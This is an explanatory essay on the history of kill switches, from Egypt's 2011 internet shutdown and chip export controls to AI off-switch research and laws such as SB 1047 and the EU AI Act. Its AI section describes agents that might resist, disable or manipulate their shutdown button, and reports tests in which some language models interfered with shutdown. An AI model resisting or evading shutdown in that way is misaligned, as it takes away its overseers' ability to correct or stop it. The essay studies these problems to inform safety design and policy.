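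The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated the shutdown's direct cost at about $90 million, not counting losses in industries that relied on the internet, such as tourism. Some Egyptians got around the shutdown by dialing foreign internet providers over landlines, or by leaving voice messages that a service from Google and Twitter posted online.

The shutdown did not stop the protests. Huge crowds marched on 28 January, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Some researchers have argued that the shutdown backfired by sending people into the streets to find out what was happening. That is plausible but hard to prove, since organizers had already planned the marches and many Egyptians would have come anyway.

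Egypt's method depended on a few companies carrying nearly all the country's traffic and obeying at once. The United States had thousands of internet providers, and some would probably have challenged a shutdown order in court. A president could still have done a lot of damage by phoning the largest ones.

### The American debate after Egypt

Before Egypt's shutdown, the bill's American critics had relied mostly on arguments about what a president might do with its vague wording. Afterward, they could point to a government that had cut off its citizens' internet access during a political crisis, and the sponsors had to explain why their bill was different.

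According to eWeek's *U.S. Senators Say Cyber-Security Bill Different From Egypt's Web 'Kill Switch'*, the senators replied that their bill was meant to protect the country from "external attacks". I see no reason to doubt them, and the bill barred officials from listing a system solely because of activities protected by the First Amendment. But the senators' intentions in 2011 would not have bound a later president, and an order to stop carrying certain traffic works in much the same way whether officials fear hackers or protesters.

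On 17 February the three senators introduced a new version, the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act. It expressly denied the president and every other federal official the authority to shut down the internet, including under section 706. For the first time, the sponsors were proposing to limit the old power as well as add to it. But the bill did not define what counted as shutting down "the Internet". Critics were not satisfied, because disconnecting one large provider could leave millions offline without shutting down the internet as a whole. The bill also expired without a vote, and the sponsors left the emergency powers out of its successor in 2012.

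Other democracies had similar powers. Laws from 2003 and 2004 let British ministers order providers to suspend service, although a government spokesperson said in 2011 that they would do so only in a situation like a major cyberattack.

### Standard Operating Procedure 303

The US government already had a procedure for cutting mobile service, but almost nobody outside government and the phone companies knew what was in it. After the London bombings of July 2005, authorities in New York cut mobile service in several road tunnels, fearing that someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. Federal officials and the carriers then worked out a common process, which the government adopted in 2006 as Standard Operating Procedure 303.

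A state's homeland security adviser or a federal homeland security official can ask for a shutdown in a small area, such as a tunnel, or across a whole city. A federal coordinating center checks that the request is genuine by asking prepared questions, then notifies the carriers in the area. It also handles requests to restore service.

Cutting a phone signal to stop a bomb is closer in purpose to an emergency stop than anything in S. 3480. A bomb that detonates when a phone rings is an immediate physical danger, and cutting the signal might save people standing next to it. But the shutdown would also stop those people from calling for help. It could even set off a bomb with a kind of dead man's switch, designed to explode when it loses its signal.

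In August 2011 San Francisco's transit agency, BART, turned off mobile service in several underground stations for about three hours to disrupt a planned protest against a police shooting. BART switched off equipment on its own property and did not use the federal procedure, but critics quickly compared the agency to Mubarak.

EPIC asked the Department of Homeland Security for the text of the procedure in 2012. The department first said it could find no records, then found them but withheld almost everything. EPIC sued, and in November 2013 a federal judge ruled in its favor. The government appealed, arguing that someone who knew the procedure's questions could impersonate an official and block a shutdown or trigger a false one.

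In February 2015 the appeals court sided with the government. The law lets agencies withhold law-enforcement records if releasing them could reasonably be expected to endanger somebody's life or safety, and the court held that the government did not have to identify who would be endangered. It sent the case back to the lower court to decide which parts could safely be released. The department then published a heavily redacted copy, and the Supreme Court declined to hear EPIC's appeal in January 2016.

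The government was probably right to keep the questions secret, since a verification method is not much use if everyone knows it. It's harder to see why the public shouldn't know what justifies a shutdown or how long one can last.

### From protection to censorship

By the end of the decade, most writing about internet kill switches was about governments that had used them. Access Now, a digital-rights group, counted at least 213 internet shutdowns in 33 countries in 2019, including 121 in India. When the Indian government ended Kashmir's autonomy that August, it cut off the region's internet for months. In November Iran disconnected most of its people for about a week during protests over fuel prices.

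The term had changed its meaning. A factory kill switch protects people from a machine, whereas officials in Egypt and Iran shut off the internet to protect themselves from the people they disconnected. S. 3480 was much closer to the factory meaning, since its sponsors wanted to protect power plants and phone networks from attackers. But almost anyone in danger can use an emergency stop, while the people who would have lost their connections under the bill had no control over the decision.

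In September 2020 Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, and Representative Tulsi Gabbard, then a Democrat, led bills to repeal the president's emergency powers under section 706. They named their proposal the Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act. Critics had earlier used "kill switch" for a new bill whose sponsors cited section 706 in their defense, but by 2020 the term was being used for section 706 itself. Congress did not pass the repeal, and section 706 remained in force. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act of 2026, by contrast, chose the name for a power they wanted to create.

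## 2015 to 2024: the off switch in AI research and early AI law

The disputes over kill switches in phones, cars and networks were about the people who controlled the switch. Those involved assumed that the machine would obey it, like a lathe, which cannot interfere with its own stop button. From about 2014, a few AI researchers asked whether a system that pursues a goal would let anyone switch it off.

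The worry goes back at least to a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments" to keep thinking machines subservient. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to keep itself running, even without a survival instinct. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it once somebody has switched it off, so a robot that plans far enough ahead would treat being switched off as a way of failing. Skeptics answered that no machine would resist being switched off unless someone had programmed it to preserve itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) noted in *The Off-Switch Game* that this debate had been largely informal, and researchers began to replace it with small mathematical models.

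### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave the problem its usual name in *Corrigibility* (2015). They called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, including when they try to turn it off. Most of the team worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which had released the paper in October 2014 (MIRI, *New paper*, 2014).

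The paper is about an agent that chooses whatever action it expects to score highest on a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The programmers have a shutdown button. Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function that meets five requirements:

- The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
- It has no reason to stop people from pressing it.
- It has no reason to press the button itself or to get somebody else to.
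- Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The second and third requirements are hard to meet together. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from continuing its work. If shutting down earns it only 2 points, it gains by keeping people away from the button, even if its work suffers somewhat. If shutting down earns it 20, it gains by getting people to press the button, and if it can't reach the button itself, it might do something harmful to alarm them into pressing it.

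An obvious fix is to make the two outcomes worth the same to the agent. Soares and colleagues examined a technique by their co-author Stuart Armstrong that does this by adjusting the agent's score when somebody presses the button. The adjustment equals the score the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed it, minus the value it places on being shut down. The agent is then indifferent to whether the button is pressed and won't give up even a fraction of a point to change the chance of a press.

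Unfortunately, the agent also won't give up a fraction of a point to keep the shutdown button working, because the compensation covers its losses either way. If it writes software for a fleet of construction machines, and making them obey the button takes slightly more effort, it will leave that feature out.

The payment can also give the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose a coin toss will earn the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so it expects 5 points on average. The agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent would expect 10 points if the button isn't pressed, and the payment for a press would rise to 10 to match. By its own calculation, the agent would get 10 points whichever way the coin lands.

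Soares and colleagues thought it was no better to penalize an agent for deception or for blocking the button, because an agent with a reason to deceive people would look for a method the penalty didn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. None of the utility functions they tried met all five requirements.

Even with a perfectly obedient agent, someone would have to define "shut down". An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it immediately let go of its heavy machinery, while making everything safe might require it to stay partly active for days. This is the same problem as the hoist and the engine block, except that a hoist designer knows in advance what the hoist will lift.

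Soares and colleagues used the shutdown button as the simplest case of accepting correction and did not expect anyone to fit one to a real agent. They thought the eventual solution might look nothing like a utility function, so their failed attempts are weak evidence about AI systems that don't work by maximizing one. The five requirements have outlasted the attempted solutions, and Nayebi (2026) still used a paraphrase of them to define corrigibility.

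### Safe interruptibility and the "big red button"

Many AI systems learn by trial and error from a reward, a number that scores the results of their actions. The 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* examines what such a system learns from being stopped. Laurent Orseau of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns about 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay in. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but has taught it to avoid the more important job. A more capable robot might learn to disable its off button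 instead.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution has two parts. An interruption temporarily replaces the robot's own choice of action, so the robot does not register it as an event in the world, as it would register rain. The robot must also learn in a way that these forced actions don't distort in the long run. One standard method, Q-learning, already does this, because it values each action by the best action that could come next, whatever the robot did next. Another, called Sarsa, uses the action that did come next, so forced stops lower the value of the actions leading up to them. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by having Sarsa use the action the robot would have chosen if left alone.

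The proofs are about what happens after very long learning, and they require that early in its training the robot sometimes carries on after somebody presses the button. If people stopped it every time in some situation, it might never learn what to do there. The chance that the button works rises toward certainty only over time, which would be unacceptable in a factory emergency stop.

The paper also assumes that the designers chose the right reward, whereas Soares and colleagues worried about designers who had chosen the wrong goal. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether their approach extends to methods that adjust an agent's behavior directly. Developers now use such methods in training language models.

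Orseau and Armstrong themselves used the phrase "big red button" in their paper's summary. They assumed that such a button existed, rather than building one, and studied how using it would affect the robot's learning. The press called it a "kill switch" and reported that it was being built. The headline of TechRadar's *Don't panic* said Google was building one for dangerous AI, and the World Economic Forum ran the headline *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Further down, the TechRadar article did report that the aim was to prevent AI systems from wanting to disable the button.

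The word "kill" was also misleading, since the aim was to let people interrupt a robot repeatedly and have it go back to work each time. Orseau sounded calmer than the coverage. He told the BBC that it was sane to be concerned but that current knowledge "doesn't require us to be worried", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over* (2016).

### The off-switch game

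Soares and colleagues had tried to make an agent indifferent to its switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead looked for conditions under which a robot would prefer to let humans keep control of the switch.

Their game has a robot and a human. The robot can take a proposed action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows how good or bad the action would be.

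In an example that is not from the paper, the robot estimates a 0.7 probability that its action is worth +10 to the human and a 0.3 probability that it is worth -15.

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 - 0.3 × 15 = 2.5.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad.

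The expected value of waiting is 4.5 higher than that of acting, because the human prevents an expected loss of that size. So the robot does better by its own standard if it leaves the switch alone.

If the human makes mistakes at a rate *e*, blocking good actions and allowing bad ones equally often, waiting is worth 7(1 - *e*) - 4.5*e*, or 7 - 11.5*e*. Waiting is better than acting only if *e* is below about 0.39. If the human decided by tossing a coin, *e* would be 0.5 and waiting would be worth 1.25, so the robot would do better to bypass the switch.

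The robot's decision depends on its own confidence as well as the human's competence. With the same payoffs, if the robot were 99 percent sure the action was good, acting would be worth 9.75 and waiting would be worth 9.9 - 10.05*e*. It would wait only if the human erred less than about 1.5 percent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, waiting can only match the best alternative, and it does so only if the human always chooses correctly.

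They also modeled a fallible human, though a more forgiving one than in the example above, who errs mostly when little is at stake. For a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve, they derived a formula for the advantage of waiting:

advantage = σ² × *r* - |μ| × *c*

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's estimate, *r* measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its true value rises, and *c* is the chance that the human overrules what the robot would have done. Waiting therefore helps when the robot is unsure and the human's decisions depend on an action's true value, but not when the robot is confident and the human is erratic. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

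"The Off-Switch Game" proves that a robot with the right kind of goal and enough uncertainty would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. It does not show how to build such a robot, and the result depends on several assumptions. The robot's goal must be to serve the human's interests, and it must be unsure what they are. The human must have useful information that the robot lacks. Waiting for the human must do no harm, which isn't true if a car is about to hit something. The human's decision must also be the robot's only way to learn more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

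The assumption about human judgment seems the most likely to fail. As AI systems improve, they will probably face more decisions on which they are confident and the human is more likely to be wrong. In the game, those are the cases in which a system has a reason to bypass the human. Designers could make a system less confident than its evidence justifies, but the paper's simulations suggest that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later summarized the paper as finding that a useful robot needs a fine balance of uncertainty.

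Researchers have since tested whether language models comply with shutdown, and some models have interfered with it in some of the tests.

### The European Parliament's robotics resolution

Lawmakers took up the off switch at about the same time, mostly without worrying that systems might resist it. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament voted 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, for a resolution on civil law rules for robots. An annex contained a model license under which robot designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with reasonable design objectives.

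This was an early official text on AI that used "kill switch" as a favorable term for a safety feature. Describing a kill switch as a way of opting out is a little strange, because opting out normally means one person declines a service, whereas an emergency stop halts the machine for everyone.

The resolution asked the European Commission to propose EU legislation, which Parliament cannot formally do itself. It did not require anyone to install kill switches, although a BBC headline before a committee vote that January had suggested that members would be deciding whether robots needed them. The switches were one line in a suggested license that never became law.

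### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, lending, medical devices and the management of critical infrastructure.

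The final text adds a requirement that was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal: the stop procedure must let the system come to a halt in a safe state. This brings it much closer to the engineers' idea of an emergency stop. Software that ranks job applicants may only need to stop producing rankings and hand the applications to a person, but software that balances a power grid needs something to take over when it stops.

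"AI kill switch" would be a fair description of Article 14 for a single system, but not for AI in general. The button belongs to the organization using that system, and pressing it doesn't affect other customers of the same developer. The article also doesn't cover a general-purpose model merely because the model is very capable. (A separate article lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, which is closer to a product recall.)

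The duty was due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. CNBC reported in its headline that the pledges included a "kill switch".

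The companies had in fact promised that, in the most extreme cases, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds, as The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reported. An emergency stop acts on a machine that is already running, whereas a company could keep this promise without having any means of shutting a system down. The pledge didn't require companies to prepare or test a way of withdrawing a model, although one could argue that "deploy" includes keeping a model in service, so that a company would have to withdraw one that turned out to be too dangerous.

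Each company would also decide for itself which risks were intolerable, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, and would publish its thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. Publishing the thresholds was still useful, because outsiders could then accuse a company of exceeding limits it had set itself.

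### California's SB 1047

California came closer to enacting a shutdown requirement for the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in February, and the California Legislature passed it at the end of August. The bill covered models whose training used more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions. It was meant to prevent mass casualties and other disasters on that scale, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

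The bill defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and all derivatives of it that the developer controlled, including unmodified copies. Before beginning training, a developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly.

A less noticed section gave a similar duty to companies that run large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to shut down the resources the customer was using to train or run models. The table compares these two duties with Article 14.

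| Question | EU AI Act, Article 14 | SB 1047, developers | SB 1047, computing clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds it? | The people overseeing the system for the organization that uses it | The developer | The company running the cluster |
| What triggers it? | The overseers' judgment | Conditions that the developer sets out in its safety protocol | The bill names no conditions |
| What does it reach? | One high-risk system | Training, and every copy the developer controls | Computing resources that one large customer is using |
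| How fast does it act? | No set time | "Promptly" | "Promptly" |
| What state does it leave behind? | Halted in a safe state | Stopped, after the developer considers the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure | Stopped, with no similar caution |

Under the bill, the developer decided when to shut down a model. No official could do so directly, though the state attorney general could ask a court for an order against a company that broke the law. The bill's largest fines applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, they could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or about $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

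Opponents focused on open-weight models. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, because developers can't control a model after releasing it. Meta, which publishes the weights of some of its models, warned lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models", in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI also opposed the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024).

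Whether Li had misread the bill depends on the version. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary mostly critical of the bill's opponents, called this case ambiguous. Amendments in June had limited the duty over derivatives, including plain copies, to those the developer controlled, but the line about the covered model itself had no such limit, so Li could reasonably worry about it. The final amendments added that limit, and her objection no longer applied to the shutdown duty.

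The fix left out copies on other people's computers, which a developer would have the most trouble stopping in an emergency. The cluster rule might have covered some of them, if they were running on a large enough rented system. For the rest, the bill relied on a separate provision banning developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing catastrophic harm.

Supporters of open-source AI had more reason to worry about that ban than about the kill switch. Brookings cited evidence that a determined person could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have decided that publishing a dangerous model's weights was itself careless. Brookings replied that developers already had a duty of reasonable care under existing law, so the bill would have restricted open releases only where it required more than reasonable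 care.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) mentioned the duty to be able to turn off models, but Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) did not discuss shutdown. He objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

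The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, answered that rules about how people may use a dangerous model can't be enforced once they have it, so the law has to apply when a company develops it. This argument is strong for open-weight models but weaker for hosted ones, since a developer can watch how customers use its service and cut them off. Newsom was right that a cost threshold would miss some dangerous models, but that is a reason to add other tests to the bill, not to drop the requirement that developers of the largest models be able to turn them off. He returned to the idea of an AI kill switch in 2026.

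## 2022 to 2026: the dispute over kill switches in AI chips

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. Most of these chips were graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Export controls apply at the point of sale. Officials can refuse a license for a shipment to Shanghai, but they have no direct way of knowing where a chip goes after it legally reaches a warehouse in Malaysia.

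Smugglers took advantage of this. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explained that they usually import the chips legally through a company in a third country, relabel them and ship them to China, after which the company disappears. A shipment might hold a handful of chips or 10,000. The article also cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips to China in three months. Market vendors in Shenzhen have openly sold controlled chips, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 statement by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that there was no evidence of any diversion.

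The Commerce Department's enforcement office had too few resources to track chips through several countries, so some researchers proposed building part of the enforcement into the chips themselves.

### Three mechanisms

Two think-tank reports from January 2024 set out early versions of the idea. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed operating licenses for AI chips in data centers and argued that these would not require backdoors or secret monitoring of users. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* examined a similar licensing scheme, as well as a design that would limit which other chips a chip could connect to, making it harder to build a supercomputer from chips sold for smaller jobs. RAND presented both mechanisms as ways to let companies export chips that the rules would otherwise block.

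The later dispute involved three mechanisms:

- Location verification lets somebody outside the chip check where it is.
- An expiring license lets the chip run for a fixed time or a fixed amount of work, after which it stops or slows down unless the issuer renews the license.
- Remote disabling makes the chip stop working when somebody sends it a command.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes a chip whose location an outside authority can check from one that works out its own location and restricts itself in a forbidden area. The second design is called geofencing. Like the impaired-driving device in a car, the chip would stop without anyone sending a command.

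| Question | Location verification | Expiring license | Remote disabling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds it? | Whoever runs the checks | Whoever issues the licenses | Whoever can send the command |
| What triggers it? | A routine check | Nobody renewing the license | A deliberate command |
| What does it reach? | Chips that answer the check | Chips built or updated to need a license | Chips that the command can reach |
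| How fast does it act? | It finds a location in milliseconds but stops nothing | When the license runs out, perhaps after months | Once the command arrives |
| What state does it leave behind? | The chip keeps working | The chip stops or slows down until somebody renews the license | The chip is off, perhaps for good |

An expiring license is a dead man's switch. If a license lasts 90 days and a smuggler takes the chip on day 30, the chip could run for up to 60 more days. That is slow for an emergency but probably good enough for export enforcement, because a chip that stops working after two months isn't worth much to a smuggler.

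A license is also harder to evade than a disabling command. A smuggler can block the command by disconnecting the chip from the internet, but a disconnected chip that needs a license stops working when the license runs out. Licensing is riskier for honest customers, though, because their chips also stop working if the issuer goes bankrupt, loses its signing key or falls out with their government.

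### What a location check can show

The usual method is to time how long the chip takes to answer a message. A computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) points out that advanced AI chips already have the necessary features, and that manufacturers could add the check by updating the chips' firmware, the basic software that runs them.

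Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge went out. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond. The message had to go out and come back, so it had at most 5 milliseconds each way:

5 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore at most about 1,000 km from the server. Hainan, the large island off China's south coast, is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip isn't there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. (Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, which would raise the limit to 1,500 km and still rule out both.)

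The chip is probably much closer than 1,000 km, since cables take detours and the equipment along the way adds delay. Delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen could put another computer next to the server to reply in the chip's place, but that computer would have to forward each challenge to Shenzhen for the chip to sign. The round trip is about 5,000 km, so the reply would take at least 25 milliseconds.

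A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 km away, a range that includes most of China, or it could be in a nearby Malaysian data center with a bad connection. Ruling out a country is also hard from just across its border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out, and few real connections are that fast. Using several servers helps, because the chip has to be within range of every server that gets a quick reply.

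Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip was when it responded, so a chip that doesn't respond might be in China, broken or unplugged. The check also can't show who is using a chip, so chips in a data center abroad would pass even if a Chinese company were renting their computing power. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that some Chinese companies rent computing power from Nvidia chips this way.

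A smuggler who copied a chip's secret key could also have another machine answer in the chip's place. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still be a cheap deterrent, because anyone smuggling chips for a large data center would have to fake the locations of thousands of them. This seems right if the attack has to be repeated on each chip, but a flaw in the shared firmware might let someone fake all the locations at once.

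### The Chip Security Act and China's summons

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version a week later. In *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025), Cotton's office presented the bill as a way to improve oversight of advanced chips and to have two departments study promising security mechanisms. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location verification.

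That month the administration said it would again allow sales to China of the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules. The administration had stopped those sales in April. But on 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over what it called serious security issues with the chip.

Some of the regulator's evidence came from the United States. According to a press report reposted as *Nvidia warns of disaster*, the regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". The Chinese statement can also be read as claiming only that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature, which would be a much weaker accusation, since a company can know how to build a control without having put it in the H20.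 The regulator also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and so used a proposal for future chips as a reason to suspect existing ones.

Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American chips, which gave it another reason to discourage purchases of the H20. But because its main rival was openly debating controls in exported chips, it still had good reason to ask what the chips contained, much as the Pentagon did about foreign chips in 2008.

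### Nvidia's statement and the replies

Nvidia published its answer in English and Chinese on 5 August, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber, the company's chief security officer, wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". "Do not" was a factual assurance to Chinese regulators and customers, and "should not" was an argument to American policymakers who were considering requirements for chips.

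Reber argued that a built-in control is a single point of failure. If one secret can disable every chip of a certain type, criminals and hostile governments will try to get it, and a customer can't remove a flaw that is part of the hardware. He also argued that customers would lose trust in American technology. A hospital or foreign government has an obvious reason to buy elsewhere if somebody in Washington can turn its computers off.

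The third argument was the precedent of the Clipper Chip. Clipper was built for eavesdropping, so it is weak evidence about kill switches, but it is better evidence that government experts can design a mechanism, with official assurances of its safety, and still leave a serious flaw that an outsider finds within about a year.

Reber also rejected the comparison with services that help people find or wipe a lost phone, because those are optional software that the user controls. He was right about the difference, because even California's phone law lets the owner decline the lock, and a control meant to stop smugglers would not work if the person holding the chip could decline it.

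These are good arguments against remote disabling, and the first two also count against expiring licenses. They are much weaker against location verification, which leaves the chip running whatever the result. The bill's supporters made this their main reply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia's slogan and says the group doesn't want those things in chips either.

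Some critics objected to location checks themselves. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the added capability could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. The concern is fair because any software that answers outside messages gives attackers something to probe. But its seriousness depends on the design. An attacker who broke a well-isolated location check might learn only where some chips are, while one who broke a disabling mechanism could turn them off.

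Reber's examples also suggest that the bill covers more products than it does. His list of products containing Nvidia GPUs includes medical scanners, air-traffic radar, casino machines and game consoles. The June 2026 version of the bill covers only products designed or marketed for data centers, so most of his examples would be outside it.

China's regulator accused Nvidia of selling chips that could be shut down remotely, which gave Chinese companies a reason to avoid them. Nvidia adopted the American term "kill switch" to deny the accusation and to oppose new rules in the United States. The accusation helped Nvidia's lobbying in one respect, because the company could cite it as proof that even talk of such controls damaged trust in American chips. But the proposal before Congress was mainly about locating chips, and a slogan against kill switches made that easy to miss.

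As with the suspect military chips, outsiders had no simple way to check Nvidia's factual claim. The company had strong commercial reasons to tell the truth, because if anyone found a hidden switch, it would probably destroy Nvidia's business in China and badly damage it elsewhere, but the company would have had the same reasons to deny a switch it believed nobody could find.

### Whether the bill required a kill switch

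The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), came closer to a kill switch than its supporters later suggested. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in covered chips before export. It also ordered the department to study additional mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Disabling a chip is presumably one such method. If the department found a mechanism appropriate, the bill obliged it to require that mechanism within two years.

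The May 2025 text would have required location verification, ordered a study that could cover disabling chips, and obliged the department to act if it approved of the findings. The text did not itself require a kill switch, but it was reasonable to warn that it could lead to one.

The sponsors soon changed their approach. The 15 July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) added that nothing in the bill directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The draft came three weeks before Reber's statement, so the term was already in the bill, as an example of what it did not require, before Nvidia made it a slogan.

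By June 2026 the proposal was milder still. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the disclaimer but drops the study of changing how stolen chips work. It requires a reliable way to verify whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip, but the method doesn't have to use timed messages. Regular inspections of the customer's data center could count, as could a trusted company's confirmations that it still has all its chips. The amendment also doesn't direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

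Supporters overstated the disclaimer, though. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, and the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) said an earlier version ensured that the required mechanisms would not affect how chips work. The June text provides only that nothing in the section may "be construed to direct" the department to require a kill switch, which leaves open whether the department may choose to require one.

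This matters because of two other provisions. One preserves all the department's existing powers over exports. The other requires the department to keep looking for enhancements, which may include methods for preventing unauthorized use of chips, and lets it require any that it finds appropriate. A future official might argue that these provisions let the department require a disabling mechanism. A company challenging that decision could answer that Congress specifically said it wasn't asking for kill switches. The company would probably have the better argument about what Congress intended, but the wording doesn't settle the question.

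The June text of the Chip Security Act mandates verification and expressly doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch. The original text came closer, but it only ordered a study that might have led to one. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, a commentary about a different bill, is therefore wrong when it says in passing that the Chip Security Act "mandates a kill switch for the semiconductors themselves".

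The commentary also warns that the two bills would build weaknesses into infrastructure that the American economy depends on. But the June version of the Chip Security Act imposes no requirements on chips in the United States. It would be more accurate to criticize the bill for requiring new tracking of exported chips and for not firmly ruling out a later requirement for a way to disable chips.

### From committee to the defense bill

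Bill Huizenga, the Republican who led the House version of the Chip Security Act, tried to attach it to an earlier annual defense bill with a draft amendment at the end of August 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025). Congress passes a defense bill every year, so smaller measures have a better chance as part of it. The attempt failed, and the act continued as a separate bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*).

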